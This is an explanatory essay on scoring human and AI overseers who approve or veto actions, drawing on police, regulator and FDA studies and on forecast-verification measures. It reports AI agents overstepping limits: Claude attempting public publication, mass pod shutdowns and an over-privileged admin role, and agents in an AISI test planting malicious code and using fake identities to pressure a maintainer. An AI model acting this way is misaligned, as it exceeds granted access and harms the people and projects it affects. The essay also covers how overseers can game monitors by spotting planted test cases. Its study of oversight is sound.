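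In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. People are most likely to examine their reasoning when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they decide. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, because otherwise they may adopt its views. An overseer whose manager often complains about delays knows which answer the manager prefers, but would find an independent panel's opinions harder to guess.

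Process accountability can become a formality. Overseers who must give a reason for each decision may paste in the same sentence every time, or write a long justification for a decision made in a second. Such reasons are less likely to sway a panel that estimates the probability of harm before reading them. Overseers who follow a thorough process can still make bad decisions if they cannot recognise danger, so employers also need evidence, from planted cases or real outcomes, of how often overseers detect danger.

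Using reviews to judge people may also make the reviews less honest. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research showing that ratings are typically less accurate when raters know the employer will use them for administrative decisions. People who expect punishment also become defensive and share less information. The International Association of Chiefs of Police's template, *After Action Review*, bans searches for "the guilty" and keeps the reviews out of personnel evaluations.

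An employer can avoid this conflict by separating the two tasks. Overseers could discuss difficult cases in after-action reviews that have no effect on their pay or promotion. A panel could separately rate a random sample of their decisions from the saved files, so no one would have to admit a mistake.

### Anthropic's three prevented incidents

When Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it described three actions that the check had blocked inside the company:

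- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.
- When asked to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

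These incidents are good evidence that the check sometimes stops dangerous actions, but they do not show how often. Anthropic chose the examples and did not say how many actions the check had blocked or how many of those were harmless. The same three incidents could come from a check that blocked 30 actions, nearly all dangerous, or from one that blocked 30,000 and obstructed a lot of useful work.

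A panel would probably give the three blocks different amounts of credit. The deletions would almost certainly have interrupted the training jobs, although the amount of work lost would have depended on how much progress the jobs had saved. The damage from publishing the report would have depended on what it contained and who found it. The administrative role would have done harm only if someone misused it or Claude made a further mistake with it.

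The rate of wrong vetoes matters less if a block does little harm. Anthropic reports that in all three cases Claude found a safer approach or consulted the user. To show whether this was typical, the company could publish the total number of blocks and have outsiders rate a random sample of them, mixed with actions the check allowed. The three incidents would also make good models for planted test cases, since each arose from an ordinary task.

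### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the change.

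This veto left much better evidence than most. The proposed code still existed after the refusal, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI also had records of the agent's actions, which showed that it had researched the maintainers and created the false identities. A maintainer who rejects a stranger's code ordinarily has no such records.

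Employers who run AI agents often have similar records and could check them after a veto for signs that the agent was trying to deceive the overseer. The records would be less useful when an agent makes an honest mistake. In the Terraform accident, they would show an agent trying to clean up duplicates, as its user wanted.

The amount of harm the refusal prevented is less certain, because another maintainer or a user might have noticed the malicious code before it spread. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

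AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, which is more informative than a list of selected incidents. But those figures measure the agents' behaviour and are little help in judging how well the maintainer tells good contributions from bad ones. Someone who rejected every stranger's code would also have stopped this attack. To assess the maintainer's judgement, a panel would need to see the code and messages as they appeared at the time, mixed with honest contributions that the same maintainer had accepted or rejected.

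## Which scores reward neither blocking everything nor approving everything

Planted cases, random releases, expert panels and comparisons between colleagues can all produce evidence about an overseer. An employer still has to turn that evidence into a score, and overseers who know how it is calculated may change their behaviour to raise their score. Studies of police officers and regulators suggest that people in such jobs avoid whichever mistake is more likely to bring a complaint.

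### Police who drove past trouble

In 1998, after a scandal over crimes committed by an anti-gang squad, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began sending every complaint against an officer to its internal investigators. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers that year, compared with an average of 13 a year from 1992 to 1997. Officers could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took nearly nine months.

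Officers called their response "drive and wave". In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) found that arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. In November 2002, with thousands of complaints waiting, the department let commanding officers dismiss those they considered frivolous. By 2006, the arrest rate had returned to its 1998 level.

The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department saw almost no change in its arrest rate over the same years, even at stations surrounded by LAPD territory. Arrests by other agencies inside that territory did not follow the LAPD's pattern either. The reversal in 2002 is especially good evidence because the LAPD did not publicise the new rule, so a change in the public's willingness to help the police is unlikely to explain it.

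Fewer arrests might be an improvement if the arrests officers stopped making would have involved abuse. The stricter system probably restrained officers, since their use of force per crime was 35% higher in the four years after the department relaxed it than in the two years before. But homicides in LAPD territory rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002 and then fell by 30% over three years, while those in the sheriff's territory stayed level and then rose. Prendergast is somewhat cautious about the homicide result because the two areas already had different trends before the reform.

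An arrest resembles a veto because the person it stops knows about it and can complain. The victim of an unsolved crime seldom knows whether an officer tried to solve it. In early 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect complaints the department upheld were about failing to investigate properly. The reform therefore made it riskier for officers to intervene, but no riskier to do nothing.

Prendergast suggests checking a random selection of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up. Body cameras might not help, because they mostly strengthen complaints from people officers stopped. An employer could create the same imbalance by recording an overseer's vetoes in detail but approvals in a single line.

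### Regulators who keep companies quiet

Fear of complaints can also make an overseer too lenient. In Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), a regulator must decide whether to review an electricity company's prices. A review is worthwhile if the company's costs have fallen, but only the company knows its costs for certain. The company protests publicly if the regulator reviews prices when costs haven't fallen, but keeps quiet if the regulator fails to review them when costs have fallen.

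In this model, able regulators follow the evidence because a correct tough decision shows their skill. Less able regulators sometimes leave prices alone whatever the evidence suggests, since nobody will find out if that was a mistake. If they always did this, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would want to make some too.

Leaver tested the idea on American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about impressing their next employer, so they should be more willing to start a review when costs fall. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly chance of a review by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at the bottom of their range, and had no effect when they were at the top. An extra year in the term was also associated with the average household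 saving about $20 a year. The data contradicted a rival theory, in which companies bribe regulators, that predicted fewer reviews under longer terms. States with longer terms may still differ from the others in ways the analysis did not capture.

These results suggest that an employer can't predict whether an overseer will be too lenient or too strict without knowing who complains. A reviewer whose colleagues protest at every refused command has a reason to approve too much, while one whose manager hears only about accidents has a reason to block too much. In Leaver's model, the least able people skew their decisions the most because they have the most mistakes to hide.

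### Which mistake a drug regulator fears

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Refusing a good drug is a wrong veto, and approving a harmful or useless one is a missed harm. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that officials fear missed harms more because the victims are visible. Reporters can interview the parents of a child killed by a new drug, but a patient who died waiting for a drug may never have known it existed. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

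This describes an incentive but doesn't show that the FDA is too strict. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict drug trials should be for different diseases. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. A regulator could cut this to zero by rejecting every drug, so the right figure depends on how much patients lose when an ineffective drug is approved and when an effective one is rejected. The researchers estimated those losses from American data on the burden of each disease, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm to patients.

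For pancreatic cancer, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual standard. Patients who will soon die without a treatment lose little by trying one that fails. For prostate cancer, the optimal chance was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which makes the usual standard too lenient. An earlier version of the analysis by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put the figure at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The calculation assumed that every ineffective drug has harmful side effects. If some have none, the optimal standard would be looser.

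Other researchers think the FDA already approves drugs too easily. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* (2025), given to a Senate committee, states that two-thirds of new drug approvals in 2024 rested on a single pivotal trial, up from less than a third in 2011. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 have most often rested on one study. About 10% of the drugs approved between 2018 and 2021 had pivotal trials with null findings, according to RAPS (2023).

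The chance of approving an ineffective drug depends heavily on how many trials an agency requires. If the drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, it will pass a single trial once in 40 attempts, but two independent trials only once in 1,600. An agency can therefore become much more lenient by requiring one trial instead of two, even if it keeps the 2.5% standard. It can also make exceptions. UCLA Anderson Review describes how the FDA accepts a greater risk of failure for patients who have run out of other treatments. So the FDA may be too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others.

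Refusals and delays are sometimes visible too. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that investors, financial analysts and patients' groups start to weigh in as the deadline for a decision approaches. Ramachandran cites research in which drugs approved close to the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Pressure to decide may have caused some of those problems, but difficult applications probably also take longer to review.

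### Scoring the five overseers

The table scores the five overseers on eight measures. Each overseer reviewed 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful. The last row adds 1 point for each wrong veto and 50 for each missed harm, so a lower total is better.

| Measure | Approves all | Blocks all | Blocks 50 at random | Skilled, blocks 50 | Blocks 2 certain cases | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
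| Number of vetoes | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 2 | Blocks all |
| Throughput (proposals approved) | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 950 | 998 | Approves all |
| Harms let through | 20 | 0 | 19 | 5 | 18 | Blocks all |
| Catch rate | 0% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 10% | Blocks all |
| Share of vetoes that were right | No vetoes | 2% | 2% | 30% | 100% | Blocks 2 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 98% | 2% | 93.2% | 96% | 98.2% | Blocks 2 |
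| Catch rate minus wrong-veto rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | Skilled |
| Total cost at 50 to 1 | 1,000 | 980 | 999 | 285 | 900 | Skilled |

Each of the first six measures ranks someone other than the skilled overseer first. Overseers rewarded for high throughput would approve actions without checking them, and those rewarded for a high catch rate would veto by reflex. If the reward is for the share of vetoes that were right, an overseer can get a perfect score by blocking only the most obvious dangers. The share of all decisions that were right ranks the skilled overseer below the one who approves everything, because it counts 35 wrong vetoes as seven times as bad as 5 missed harms.

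Subtracting the wrong-veto rate from the catch rate gives a score that rewards neither blocking everything nor approving everything. An overseer who approves everything has 0% for both rates, and one who blocks everything has 100% for both, so they both score zero. An overseer who blocks at random also scores zero on average, because harmful and harmless proposals are then equally likely to be blocked. To score above zero, an overseer must block a larger share of the harmful proposals than of the harmless ones.

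An overseer who blocks at random can still get an undeservedly high score by chance. About 7% of the time, 50 random vetoes would catch at least three of the 20 harmful proposals. Three catches would give a score of 0.10, the same as that of the overseer who blocked two certain cases.

Unlike d′, the difference needs no correction when an overseer approves or blocks everything.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

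Meteorologists faced this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884, John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental forecasts in which he predicted whether a tornado would occur in a given district during a given period.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 | 2,680 |

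Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Critics soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). Such a forecaster would have been useless, since the forecasts were meant to warn people.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied with a better measure in a letter to the journal *Science* the same year. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of quiet periods for which Finley had wrongly forecast one:

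28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

One score that rewards neither extreme is the catch rate minus the wrong-veto rate. When the same score is used for tornado forecasts, a forecaster who always predicts a tornado gets zero, as does one who never predicts one. The statistician William Youden proposed the same measure for medical tests in 1950, and doctors often call it Youden's index.

Peirce also suggested a second measure, which weighs the good a successful warning does against the harm a false alarm does. Finley's forecasts included 28 successful warnings and 72 false alarms, so by this measure they were worth having if a successful warning did more than about 2.6 times as much good as a false alarm did harm.

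Finley could fill in all four boxes of the table because a forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado occurs. An overseer's veto stops the action, so the employer never learns whether it would have caused harm and has to leave two of the boxes empty.

### When the two measures disagree

The difference between the rates ignores how common harm is and how bad each mistake is. Let h be the catch rate, f the wrong-veto rate, b the base rate, and k the number of wrong vetoes that are as bad as one missed harm. The average cost per proposal is then

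cost = b × k × (1 − h) + (1 − b) × f

An overseer who approves everything has an average cost of b × k. Compared with that, an overseer with a catch rate of h and a wrong-veto rate of f saves

saving = b × k × h − (1 − b) × f

This saving always ranks overseers in the same order as h − f only if both rates have the same weight, which requires b × k = 1 − b, or k = (1 − b) / b. At a base rate of 2%, k must be 49. The five-overseer example uses 50, so the two measures agree closely.

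When harm is rarer, ranking overseers by h − f can disagree badly with ranking them by the damage their mistakes do. If 1 proposal in 10,000 is harmful, h − f treats one missed harm as 9,999 times as bad as a wrong veto. Suppose a missed harm is still only 50 times as bad, and the skilled overseer's two rates stay the same. Over 10,000 proposals, this overseer's mistakes would on average do as much damage as about 370 wrong vetoes, including 357 actual wrong vetoes. Approving everything would do only as much damage as 50 wrong vetoes. The skilled overseer would still score 0.71 and the one who approves everything would score zero, so the employer would reward the overseer whose mistakes do more damage.

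The measures can also disagree at a base rate of 2% if a missed harm is not much worse than a wrong veto. If it is twice as bad, the skilled overseer's total penalty is 45, compared with 40 for the overseer who approves everything and 36 for the one who blocks two certain cases. The skilled overseer has the lowest penalty of the five only if a missed harm is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong veto.

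Neither measure separates an overseer's sensitivity from their threshold for blocking. If the skilled overseer kept the same sensitivity but blocked about 125 proposals instead of 50, the difference between the rates would rise from 0.71 to about 0.78, and the cost would fall from 285 to about 213. To find out why someone scored badly, an employer therefore needs to look at both rates, because a person who cannot recognise danger needs different help from one who recognises it but blocks too seldom.

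In *Beyond Accuracy*, one AI overseer rejected 58% of the correct restaurant recommendations at first, rising to 96% as the account attached to each recommendation became more detailed. If it still caught nearly all the flawed ones, as the five models together did, its score on Peirce's measure fell from about 0.4 to almost zero, a decline that its catch rate alone would not have shown.

### Scoring stated probabilities

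A veto doesn't show how dangerous the overseer thought an action was. An employer can learn more by asking the overseer to state the probability of harm before deciding, then scoring that number once somebody knows the truth. A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Lower scores are better. Here is the calculation for an overseer who rates four planted commands:

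| Command | Stated chance of harm | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a live database | 70% | 1 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Install a malicious package | 40% | 1 | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Restart a test server | 20% | 0 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Delete temporary files | 10% | 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the overseer's average Brier score is 0.125. Someone who answered 0% every time, or 100% every time, would score 0.50 on this test. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25.

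To see why honesty pays, suppose the overseer believes the chance of harm is q but says p. The expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The overseer cannot change the second term on the right. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the overseer always does best by answering honestly.

Under many simpler rules, an overseer can expect a better score by misreporting a probability. Suppose the employer based the penalty on the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, instead of the squared gap, and an overseer believed a command had a 10% chance of causing harm. Reporting 10% would bring an expected penalty of 0.18, while reporting 0% would bring only 0.10, so the overseer would do better to call the command perfectly safe. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap, honesty is the better choice because the expected penalty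 is 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%.

### Where a proper rule breaks down

The proof assumes that the employer scores every answer. If the employer scores only actions that ran, the overseer can avoid a penalty by blocking actions that look risky.

Suppose the employer blocks any command that the overseer rates at 2% or more. An overseer who thinks a command has a 1.5% chance of causing harm expects a penalty of about 0.015 for saying so. Rating it at 2% gets the command blocked, and the penalty is zero because nobody learns the outcome. With labels this selective, even a proper scoring rule gives the best score to an overseer who rates every command at 2% or more, which blocks them all.

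The employer can fix this by scoring only planted cases. It can also release some blocked actions at random and weight them as Stripe does, which makes the expected penalty the same as if every case were scored. Both methods work only if the overseer cannot tell which cases will be scored.

When harm is rare, unskilled forecasts can also look excellent. At a base rate of 2%, an overseer who says 0% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0200, and one who always states the base rate gets 0.0196. Employers should therefore compare each overseer's score with the score for always stating the base rate. An overseer who cannot beat that score has shown no ability to tell proposals apart.

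The Brier score also punishes small exaggerations very lightly. An overseer who believes the chance of harm is 1% but says 3% to get a command blocked expects to lose only 0.0004. A person who fears blame for accidents would gladly accept that penalty. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the overseer gave to what happened. It is stricter about mistakes at the low end of the scale. If the true chance of harm is 2% and an overseer always says 0.1%, the expected Brier score is only about 2% worse than for an honest answer, while the expected logarithmic score is about 42% worse. But an overseer who says 0% about a single harmful command receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, so employers would have to set a lowest permitted answer.

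### What each score needs and how people could game it

Employers can cheaply calculate some scores from an ordinary log, but overseers can improve those scores without reading the cases they judge. More informative scores require evidence that employers must pay to collect.

| Score | What the employer must know | Where it comes from | How an overseer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vetoes | Decisions | Log | Block harmless proposals |
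| Throughput | Decisions | Log | Approve without reading |
| Harms let through | Harms after approvals | Accident reports | Block anything doubtful |
| Catch rate | Decisions on known harmful cases | Planted cases | Block everything |
| Share of vetoes that were right | What blocked actions would have done | Random release, replays or an expert panel | Block only obvious dangers |
| Catch rate minus wrong-veto rate | Decisions on known harmful and harmless cases | Planted cases of both kinds | Learn to recognise planted cases |
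| Total cost | Both rates, the base rate and the cost ratio | Planted cases, a reviewed sample of real proposals and a decision by the institution | Recognise planted cases, or argue for a convenient cost ratio |
| Brier score | Stated probabilities and true outcomes | Planted cases or weighted random releases | Recognise scored cases, or shade answers to get a preferred decision |

The difference between the rates is easier to use than total cost when the evidence comes from a test. To save time, an employer may make half the test cases harmful, although only 2% of real proposals are. This mix doesn't affect the calculation of either rate, because each comes from one kind of case, though it may affect how people behave. To estimate total cost, the employer must put both rates into the cost formula with the real base rate of 2%. Adding up the costs of mistakes on the test would give missed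 harms far too much weight.

Even the better scores are noisy for individuals. If the skilled overseer reviewed 100 harmful and 100 harmless planted cases, a measured score of 0.71 would have a margin of error of about 0.09. This is precise enough to distinguish the skilled overseer from any of the other four, but not to justify giving one person a bonus for scoring 0.74 when a colleague scored 0.70.

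Comparing how many harms overseers let through on similar real cases can expose someone who has learned to spot planted cases, although this takes much longer than testing with planted cases. An overseer who scores very well on the tests but misses as many real harms as someone blocking at random is probably recognising the tests.

### Veto quotas

An employer who suspects rubber-stamping may require a minimum number of vetoes. Suppose the overseer who blocked only two proposals, both certain to be harmful, now has to block 50. The simplest way to comply is to add 48 vetoes at random. On average, these would catch fewer than one of the 18 remaining harmful proposals and block 47 harmless ones. If missing a harmful proposal counts 50 times as much as blocking a harmless one, the total penalty would rise slightly, from 900 to about 904, even though the log would look much more like the skilled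 overseer's.

A veto quota could help if the overseer can recognise danger but has been reluctant to block, because the extra vetoes would then go to the most suspicious proposals. Since a quota changes only how readily the overseer blocks, an employer should first use planted cases to find out whether reluctance is the problem.

A maximum number of vetoes can do as much damage as a minimum. The skilled overseer should block about 125 proposals at 50 to 1, so a limit of 50 would result in a penalty of 285 instead of about 213. Fixed limits also don't adjust to changes in the proposals. In a month with no harmful proposals, a minimum of 50 vetoes guarantees 50 wrong ones. If a faulty new version of an AI agent then submits 100 harmful proposals, a maximum of 50 vetoes lets at least 50 of them through.

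Prendergast raises a similar objection to judging police officers by their arrests. Doing so would encourage officers to get involved, but also to make false arrests. Los Angeles street officers made only five or six arrests a year for the most serious category of crimes, so chance would strongly affect any ranking.

### Who should set the threshold

An overseer who decides alone how much risk to accept will probably consider the personal consequences of each mistake, which may differ greatly from the consequences for everyone else. Suppose a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrong veto for the organisation, but the overseer expects a reprimand 1,000 times as unpleasant as a colleague's complaint about a delay. The overseer's best threshold is then about 0.1%, while the organisation's is about 2%. With the skilled overseer's sensitivity, this person would block about half of all proposals,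 for a total loss of about 490. If the reprimand were only five times as unpleasant as the complaint, the overseer's best threshold would be about 17%, which would mean blocking fewer than 30 proposals, for a total loss of about 390. The same person could reduce the loss to about 213 by using the organisation's threshold.

This is a strong reason for the institution to decide how bad each mistake is. The overseer can still estimate the probability of harm, the part of the decision that depends on reading the case. Separating the two tasks also makes blame fairer. If a command causes an accident after the overseer honestly put the probability of harm at 1% and the institution's rule let it run, it was the institution that chose to accept that risk.

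The institution should set a cost ratio or a probability threshold rather than a veto rate, because the best veto rate depends on the overseer's skill. In the radiology study by Chan and colleagues, more skilled radiologists tended to give less weight to missed cases relative to unnecessary diagnoses. Giving everyone the same cost ratio would remove that difference in weighting while still letting less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients.

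Different actions need different ratios, just as pancreatic and prostate cancer call for different standards. An employer could publish a ratio of 5 to 1 for deleting a test database and 1,000 to 1 for deleting a live one, which gives thresholds of about 17% and 0.1%. Overseers will sometimes know that a case doesn't fit its category, for instance because the test database holds the only copy of some customer records. They should be able to move such a case to another category and record why.

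Institutions can also choose the ratio badly. A lender that sets its own threshold may ignore the losses of applicants it wrongly refuses, and a company under pressure to release software may exaggerate the harm of delays. People who can be harmed by both mistakes should therefore have some influence over the ratio. Montazerhodjat and Lo point to public meetings at which patients weighed the risks and benefits of drugs differently from the FDA, and suggest using such evidence to decide how much weight their calculation gives each mistake.

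A manager can also work backwards from an overseer's threshold to the costs that would justify it. The skilled overseer's threshold of about 8% would be best if a missed harm were about 12 times as bad as a wrong veto. The manager could show the overseer this ratio and ask whether it reflects a considered view. The overseer may know something about the costs that the manager doesn't, or may never have thought about the ratio.

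The institution's estimate of the ratio need not be exact. Suppose the true ratio is 50 to 1, but the institution sets the threshold as if it were 25 to 1 or 100 to 1. With the skilled overseer's sensitivity, either mistake would raise the total loss by roughly 8%, from about 213 to about 231.
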